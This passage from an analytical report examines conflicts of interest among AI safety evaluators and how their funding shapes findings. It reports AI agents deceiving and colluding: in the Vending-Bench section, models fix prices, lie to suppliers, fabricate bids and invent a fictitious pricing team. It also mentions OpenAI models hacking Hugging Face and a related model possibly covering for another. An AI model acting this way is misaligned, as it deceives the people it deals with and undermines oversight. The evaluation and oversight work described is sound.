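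Competition gives an evaluator a reason to be harsh instead. Apollo has assessed Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems for monitoring agents while selling one itself. An evaluator in that position gains if the lab's tool looks weak, and it may also learn things that would help it improve its own product. The lab knows this and may show the evaluator less, which can make the evaluation worse even if the evaluator behaves perfectly. Investors can create the same problem indirectly, as with Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and is partly owned by Anthropic.

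### Which way the incentive points

A small calculation helps to show how these interests combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an evaluator has a $2 million contract with a lab and has found something embarrassing to the lab. Softening the report would raise the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, which is worth $600,000 on average. It would also carry a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $4 million in lost reputation, or $400,000 on average. The evaluator would therefore gain an average of $200,000 by softening the report.

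Now suppose the evaluator also sells a monitoring product, and a harsh finding would bring in $0.5 million of extra sales. If the evaluator softens the report, it loses those sales.

| Effect of softening the report (invented numbers) | No product | With a product |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of renewal: 0.3 × $2m | +$0.6m | +$0.6m |
| Risk of exposure: 0.1 × $4m | −$0.4m | −$0.4m |
| Product sales given up | $0 | −$0.5m |
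| Net result | +$0.2m | −$0.3m |

With the product, the evaluator loses $0.3 million by softening the report, so it does better to report the embarrassing finding in full. On these numbers, full reporting becomes the more profitable choice once the extra sales exceed $0.2 million. But if the evaluator had found only a minor problem, the same $0.5 million would reward it for exaggerating. For the evaluator without a product, softening stops being profitable once the chance of exposure rises above 0.15, so its incentive depends heavily on whether anyone else can check the work.

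The model leaves out most of what complicates real evaluators' decisions. It assumes that evaluators care only about money, when many researchers also care about safety and about being right. It includes no penalty for exaggerating and no chance that the lab will cut off access after a harsh report. It treats softening as a single decision, although choosing a tactful adjective is much less likely to cause a scandal than leaving out a result. It also ignores who gets the money and when. A contract renewal may earn a manager a bonus this year, while any damage to the reputations of the researchers named on the report could last much longer.

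Nobody outside an evaluator could fill in these numbers accurately, and I doubt many people inside could either.

The model is still useful for deciding what to ask about, namely the size of the contract, the value of the product sales and the odds that somebody would notice. It also shows that a second interest can reverse the effect of the first, so the number of conflicts an evaluator has is a poor guide to which way its reports might lean. The model doesn't show whether such incentives change findings, but researchers have measured this in other fields.

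### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic and Cathedral, a security startup, disagreed in public over how serious one of Cathedral's findings was, and both had a commercial reason for their position. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Its agents got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours while it was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.

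凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relaying *Washington Post* reporting, says that Cathedral claimed in a draft report to have revealed a severe gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not accurately disclosed everything it did. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

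Cathedral benefits if the intrusion looks serious, because worried companies buy security tools, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor, because its customers trust it with their data. Each company took the position that suited it, so their motives don't help much in deciding who was right. Journalists also described the event differently. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses a stronger verb than *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

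Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Cathedral's reported account doesn't contradict this. These facts support a claim that Anthropic had a real security problem, but they are weak evidence of a threat to the nation.

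The *Post* also asked an outsider, Alex Stamos, to review the draft. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have done better. He may also have a conflict, because he is chief information security officer at Cognition, which sells a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's. Still, his opinion makes it difficult to dismiss the finding as marketing.

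### What OpenAI's embedded evaluators can publish

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce give OpenAI some control over what the public learns. Apollo's terms are among the most detailed. One of its two reports will cover the incentives that training creates, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. Each will explain Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

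OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may sometimes be unable to check that conclusion. Apollo can't reveal the redacted evidence, but it is allowed to explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. It is probably the best protection in the agreement, because OpenAI gains less from removing something if Apollo can tell everyone that the removal mattered.

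The rule on employee statements is stricter. Apollo can publish them only if it has independent evidence or OpenAI attests to them. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI's records didn't show the gap and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could explain how the refusal limited its assessment, but it could not publish what the engineer said.

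There is a fair case for this rule, since employees can be wrong and a remark over lunch is not strong evidence. The limits on who can talk to Apollo are harder to defend. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly will probably hesitate. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

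Transluce has a different restriction. Its staff will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to find problems such as deception and manipulation, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. That should alert people who can act on a serious problem, but it does little to help a hospital or regulator judge OpenAI from outside.

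OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security. Screening is sensible, but here it lets the company under assessment decide which conflicts disqualify an assessor. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, but it could lose further access and the later assessment if the relationship goes badly.

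### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of reducing the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what OpenAI saw as an attempt to influence its decision during the talks, which were still under way in early December.

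The scope of access matters because Apollo is supposed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models. Access to part of one model's training might help with the claim that training did not reward subversion, but it would reveal very little about whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale similarly judged in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims and narrower than OpenAI had promised in its announcement. If Apollo went ahead on those terms and found no problems, a careless reader could conclude that it had cleared OpenAI.

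OpenAI's use of the word "initial" could mean that it planned to expand the access later. The dispute would then be partly about timing, although an expansion late in a four-month pilot might not leave Apollo enough time to use it. The two companies' quoted remarks don't establish exactly what they had agreed.

Apollo's public criticism of OpenAI is some evidence that it has not become too close to the company, since it depends on OpenAI for access and could lose future work by criticising it. But Apollo would also benefit from wider access. Its assessment would be more credible, it would gain experience that few competitors have, and, as a company that sells monitoring software, it could learn a lot from seeing how a lab monitors its own models. Apollo may still be right about the scope, because better access can be good for both the public and the evaluator's business.

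Apollo Research had also accepted terms well short of what it wanted. On 29 September it argued that meaningful outside testing required the same access as an employee. The next day, in its principles for embedded evaluations, it warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions. Seven weeks later it agreed to a pilot with limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already acknowledged that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Accepting a flawed pilot in the hope of improving it is defensible, but it is also what one would expect from an evaluator that needs a lab's permission to do its work.

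Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, wrote on X that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only with real employee-level access. Korbak has an obvious reason to criticize OpenAI, but his objection applies to any lab. Evaluators who can look only where the lab allows are unlikely to find a problem the lab hasn't thought of.

### Evaluators with no product

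An evaluator with nothing to sell can face similar pressure. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Yet METR opened its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement to see sensitive information.

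METR said in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential material but not judge its conclusions. It also said that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on information that was already public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

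METR's account is reassuring about what OpenAI did on that occasion. But readers have to take METR's word for it, and they cannot know whether its staff wrote more cautiously because they knew OpenAI would read the draft. METR has no contract to renew and no product to sell, but it could lose future access, which may be worth more to it than a contract would be. METR has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without those companies' involvement, but only because anyone could download the models.

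Under Apollo's November terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because it dislikes a finding. That is an important improvement on June, when METR had only an informal understanding to that effect. METR still considered the evaluation a valuable step forward, but warned the public not to treat it as robust formal oversight.

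## Checking whether commercial ties change findings

A commercial tie gives an evaluator a reason to shade its findings, but people often don't act on such reasons. Readers can look for signs of bias in an evaluator's published work without inside access. To learn how much such ties usually matter, they have to rely mostly on other fields, where researchers have many more cases to compare.

### Checks a reader can run

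The best check is to compare the evaluator's results with another organisation's results for the same model. This only works if the other organisation ran the test itself, since websites often copy each other's numbers. If no other organisation has run the test, a different test of the same behaviour is a weaker substitute.

A reader can also make a table of the labs and risks the evaluator has covered, with the main finding for each. The table might show that one lab's models never get a bad report, or that the evaluator focuses almost entirely on the risks closest to its own product. Gaps in coverage don't necessarily indicate bias, because some labs release models more often than others.

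Finding tests that an evaluator announced but never reported means listing each promised test or report and checking for it later. That list could now include Apollo's two reports on OpenAI and the fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to do in early 2027. If one never appears, the evaluator may have withheld it or may have lost funding or access, so it's worth asking why.

Another useful check is whether risk reports promote the evaluator's product. A link to the product is normal. A report is more suspicious if it recommends the kind of tool the evaluator sells but omits cheaper fixes, or if it describes a frightening failure but not how often it happened.

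### Trying the checks on Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated vending machine business, is hard to check against anyone else's results. Epoch AI shows scores for it but takes them from Andon's public leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page does the same for another Andon benchmark, in which agents draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. Epoch is open about this, but a reader who saw the same score on both sites could easily think that two organisations had measured it. Andon carried out all five runs averaged in each headline score. It also produced the human comparison, an estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year.

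According to TechFeed, which summarised TechCrunch's reporting in Japanese, Anthropic stated in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon published a simulation in which Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. Both companies could be right, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 in standard auditing environments and Andon tested it in a simulated competitive market. Still, Andon would probably not have published this result if it wanted to protect Anthropic, its partner.

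The table below covers the misbehaviour that Andon Labs reported in several recent models. The sources are Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and TechFeed and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| Model | Lab | What Andon reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Price cartels, lies about refunds, use of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices |
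| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Price-fixing, but less often than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Price-fixing, a lie to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Fabricated supplier bids, 11 broken agreements |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Never accepted an invitation to fix prices |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Two broken agreements |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | One broken agreement |

Anthropic has the worst results, the opposite of what we would expect if Andon favoured a partner. We can't rule out favouritism towards another company, because Andon doesn't publish a full list of its customers. The risks in the table all involve dishonest or domineering behaviour in business, which fits Andon's expertise but is also what customers of its agent platform, Pion, would most want to know about.

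The check for unreported tests found one small gap. Andon mentions other business simulations that it runs internally and gives a result from them, but outsiders can't see the other results. Leaving internal results unpublished is too common in research to count as evidence of concealment.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) criticized the company's agents rather than promoting them, concluding that they were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". One agent offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Another, asked who set its prices, invented a four-person pricing team and, when pressed, named each member. But Andon published the report a year before it announced Pion, so it had no platform to sell at the time.

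### Andon's findings on Claude Fable 5

Andon has been willing to criticise a partner's model. In a post on 9 June 2026, it called Claude Fable 5 a partial step back in alignment from Opus 4.8, which it had praised less than two weeks earlier for dropping most of the bad behaviour of previous Claude models.

In five runs of Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete, Fable 5 was the only model that started price-fixing. Opus 4.8 joined in when invited, and GPT-5.5 always refused. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from another distributor, and it planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

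Five runs are very few, so Andon did 24 more with its internal simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon checked for this and found that the share of emails that tried to coordinate was still more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

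The behaviour is harder to interpret. In an earlier round, Andon told models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, and a model that takes this literally in what it knows is a simulation may behave differently in a real shop. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to make it. Andon speculated that the model avoids what is easiest to detect rather than what does the most harm, but cautioned against reading too much into one evaluation.

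The post is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Andon hides bad news about Anthropic. Andon had also reported that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. But such criticism may do Andon very little harm. Stories about AI agents that scheme while running vending machines get press coverage, and a lab that commissions safety tests presumably expects to hear about some problems. The losses that Andon published in December, on its own platform, are better evidence of its honesty.

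### The Gujarat trial

Checks like these can reveal something about one evaluator, but they can't show what it would have written without the conflict. Researchers need a comparison group for that, and the best example comes from pollution control in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. The formal rules were strict, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports and could audit a plant for at most three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and an audit often cost less than the required measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

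Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half into a treatment group, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants typically paid.
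- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' more closely earned more.

To check audits done under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges make unannounced visits to some plants in the control group. There, 29% of auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particulate matter, a dangerous air pollutant. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, most of them just under it, while the colleges found that 59% were over it.

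The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked for treatment and control plants at the same time reported more honestly for the treatment plants. This is the most useful result for anyone judging evaluators, because it means the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average emissions at the treatment plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. But auditors in the treatment group still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

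The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them all together. They had some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argued that each part needed the others, because higher pay without re-checks might only have enriched auditors, and with re-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

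### Company-funded drug studies

The Gujarat auditors made up numbers, but studies of drugs and medical devices show that results can favour a sponsor even when the methods look sound. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled evidence from 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

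Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions. Too few papers compared side effects to say much about them.

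Standard measures of quality did not explain the difference. Manufacturers' studies were about as good as the others at randomising patients and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

One explanation is that companies choose what to measure. Their drug trials look especially favourable when they measure a stand-in for health, such as a blood test result, instead of an outcome that matters directly to patients. Another is that companies mostly fund trials of products they already expect to work. Because funding wasn't assigned at random, the review can't separate these causes as cleanly as the Gujarat trial could.

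Having another funder may slightly reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Even 80% is very high, but choosing highly cited trials may have raised the figure, since trials with exciting results are more likely to be cited often.

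### Auditors who also sold consulting

Accounting firms are the closest match to AI evaluators that also sell products, because for years they sold other services to the companies they audited. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after its accounts turned out to be badly misleading.

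Researchers could study whether commercial ties affect audits once US companies had to disclose both the audit and non-audit fees they paid their auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied the 2001 disclosures of about 3,000 companies. Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgement. Both can be signs that an auditor let managers manipulate the figures.

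Others found no such effect. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, showed that the result depended on how one measured accruals and fees, and found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to warn that such a company might fail. They suggested that auditors had too much to lose from lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

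Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no significant link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for designing financial systems or doing internal audits. Companies that paid their auditors for tax work had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors knew the business better, but those that paid for unspecified other services had more.

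By then Congress had already passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a public company's auditor from also doing its bookkeeping, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets, providing actuarial services or running its internal audit. The auditor also can't act as the client's manager, recruiter, investment banker or lawyer. It may still do most tax work if the client's audit committee approves in advance, and it may sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit. As Duflo and colleagues note, the act also put auditors under a new oversight body, but Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported.

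The mixed findings don't show that the ban was a mistake. Accruals and corrections are only indirect signs of leniency, and a few disastrous audits might not show up in an average. The ban also rests on the principle that auditors should not check their own work, which doesn't depend on statistics. An auditor that designed a company's accounting system would find it awkward to report that the system doesn't work.

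### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

AI has its own well-documented dispute, from 2025, about the ranking site Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). The site shows people two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons and reported that a few big labs could test many versions of a model privately, then make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

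Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If \(\hat{\beta}_k\) is the measured score of version \(k\), and the lab tests \(N\) versions and keeps the highest, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{\beta}_1,\dots,\hat{\beta}_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k].$$

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

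LMArena, which ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab exploits that noise when it picks the highest score. LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the figure depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

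A rough calculation helps reconcile these numbers. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 such copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error, as LMArena maintained. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best would be genuine.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity for. Singh and colleagues said they learned of the practice only after asking why their own model appeared so rarely. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a lab whose models compete on the site. LMArena had at first stressed that it published scores only for models that labs released. This reply disappointed the software developer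 Simon Willison, because a lab could still use the scores to choose which version to release.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. Labs may still test multiple versions and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every version's score and set a public limit on how many versions a lab could test at once, but the policy requires neither.

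Arena also introduced a paid evaluation service in September 2025, which LMArena's *New Product* offered to labs as well as businesses. By June 2026, it was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The practices in the 2025 paper predate that service, so sales of it can't have caused them. A ranking site's need to include popular models and keep their makers willing to take part may have been enough to cause them. The paper can't show whether the paid service has affected the rankings.

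### What carries over to evaluators with agent products

None of these studies measured bias in an evaluator that sells agent products. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) comes fairly close. It looks at companies that sell training data to labs and also rank the labs' models. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the staff of two such companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both copies' answers to 805 new questions.

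Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o chose that copy 49% of the time. This gap suggests that a company could unintentionally favour its customers' models because those models had learned its preferences. Something similar could happen if an evaluator used the same definition of deception in its tests and in the monitor it sold to a lab. But the experiment involved no money or human judges, so it demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how biased real evaluators are.

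The Gujarat results apply best to things that somebody else can measure again, such as a benchmark score or the share of attacks that a monitor catches. They are less useful for a judgement that a lab's risk is low, because nobody can check it by repeating a measurement. The auditors in Gujarat also had little reason to exaggerate pollution, whereas evaluators that sell monitoring may overstate risk. If other evaluators understate it, an average across all of them could hide both biases.

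Given the medical evidence, a reader of an evaluator's report should check the methods section and also ask why the evaluator chose those tests and whether its conclusions match its numbers. Because of Chatbot Arena's history, readers should also ask any evaluator that sees several early versions of a model how many it tested and whether the published score belongs to the best of them.

A direct study would compare reports on the same models from evaluators with and without commercial ties to the lab. Ideally, someone other than the lab would choose who tested what. This would be hard now because there are few evaluators, they mostly run different tests, and labs decide who gets access. It would be easier to start by rerunning public benchmarks. If an organisation with no ties to Andon or the labs ran Vending-Bench 2 on a dozen models, readers could at least see whether the scores held up.

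## Working out who pays for evaluation

An organisation that reran Vending-Bench 2 on a dozen models would need researchers and a lot of computing power, and would have nothing obvious to sell. Much independent evaluation has the same problem. The labs have the most money to pay for it and the most immediate use for the results.

Anyone assessing an evaluator should ask what share of its income comes from each source and who pays it the most. Few evaluators publish this, though Transluce and METR publish enough to be useful.

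### Why evaluation is hard to fund

Evaluators have only a handful of labs to sell to. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo on dividing the work between governments and companies, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that evaluators who need steady demand from labs have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. An evaluator that falls out with a lab also loses its only source of that lab's unreleased models.

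Evaluation staff are expensive because AI labs want to hire the same people. METR's *Careers* page lists base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs. In an appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that METR needs researchers who can follow labs' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that how many it can hire depends partly on how much money it can raise.

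Computing can cost as much as employing a small team. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) gives an estimated computing cost of $400,000. That would have used two-thirds of the $600,000 computing grant that Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists for July 2026.

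The public gets much of the benefit of AI evaluations but has no easy way to pay for them. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and would save each of 1,000 hospitals $5,000 by helping it avoid an unsafe model. Together the hospitals would save $5 million, but none would pay more than $5,000, and each would rather let the others pay and then read the report for free. A lab might well pay the whole $2 million, but for something slightly different, such as early warning of a problem or a report it can show to regulators.

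Selling a product avoids this problem. Most of the benefit of monitoring software goes to the company that installs it, so thousands of companies may each be willing to pay. But somebody has to build the software before anyone can buy it, and venture capital exists to fund that work. Apollo took this route when it became a public benefit corporation.

### What each source of income buys

A lab that pays for an evaluation agrees to its subject and timetable, and can decide whether to order another. Labs and evaluators rarely publish the fees. Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that evaluators unsure of their legal liability may feel pressure to sign exploitative contracts. If Transluce ever does a paid evaluation, it will disclose the payment and require the lab to do the same, including when the lab uses the result to satisfy a regulator. That requirement is a good one because a regulator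 may see only the lab's summary.

Free computing credits can be worth as much as a fee, though they look more innocent. Thieves who stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use a model, used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR lost no cash, but the theft gives some idea of how large these gifts can be. Credits probably cost the developer less than the list price, and they let it support an evaluator without paying it. If the developer withdrew them, the evaluator would have to find the money elsewhere or do less.

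The Hugging Face investigation shows another difficulty with credits, which OpenAI supplied free for an inquiry into its own models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The researchers warned that relying on OpenAI's credits could weaken the investigation. A related model might share the blind spots of the one under investigation or, in the worst case, cover for it. Cash would at least have let the investigators choose another company's model.

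Donors usually don't pay for a particular report, but they do decide which evaluators exist. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. An organisation with one donor that size should worry about losing its support, even if the donor never interferes.

Donations from labs' employees are harder to classify. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and no lab gave anything as an organisation. The donors may have wanted tougher scrutiny of their employers, and many people join labs because they worry about AI. But employees often own shares in the lab they work for, and Transluce would lose much of its revenue if Anthropic's staff took offence at a report and stopped donating.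 Its exposure may also be higher than 38%, because Transluce counts only people who worked at a lab when they gave. The figure would leave out somebody who had left Anthropic a month earlier and kept their shares.

METR has chosen a stricter rule. When Barnes wrote that appeal, METR was open to donations from lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's description of the ban for donors doesn't mention former employees or outside investors in labs, so it is worth asking whether METR accepts donations from either group.

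The stricter rule presumably costs METR some funding, since lab employees are among the people most likely to have both the money and the interest to support it. That loss is reasonable for an evaluator whose main work is judging labs' claims. An organisation that mostly builds public tools could more easily defend Transluce's choice, as long as it keeps publishing the percentages.

Government contracts can buy expertise that a public agency lacks. A small part of METR's income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders. Government money makes an evaluator less dependent on labs only to the extent that it replaces theirs. Governments also hire companies with other interests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that the data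 company Scale AI had built DualChem, a test of chemistry risks for government agencies to use. Such a contract pays for a useful test, but an agency should still ask which labs are Scale's customers.

Product sales can bring in far more than grants. Arena's $100 million annual rate of sales is more than four times Epoch's October grant. Customers also gradually gain more say over what the company builds next. Product sales make an evaluator less dependent on labs than charging them fees would if it has hundreds of customers and none is a lab. But the product may make the evaluator more dependent if its largest customer is a lab, because the lab can cancel two contracts at once.

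White Circle, which like Apollo sells monitoring software, raised $11 million in May 2026. According to RegTech Analyst's *White Circle raises $11m to hold AI accountable*, the investors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral. White Circle is not an established evaluator of frontier models, but if it began publishing reports on those labs, readers would need to know that some of the labs' employees own part of the company and have a share in its future profits.

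Geordie, an agent-security company with 37 employees, planned to spend its latest funding round mainly on engineers and an American sales team, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Independence is part of what Geordie sells, since it tells customers they need a view of their agents that doesn't come from the companies selling them. That is legitimate, but an investor who pays for a sales team expects sales, and an evaluator that wants to spend the money on unprofitable research would have to negotiate for it.

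### The case for paying through products

Apollo Research argues that charitable funding cannot keep up with demand for its work. It thinks safety research and tools are drastically behind what the risks require, and that an adequate response must be much larger than today's. A company can grow with its sales, while a nonprofit has to persuade donors again each year.

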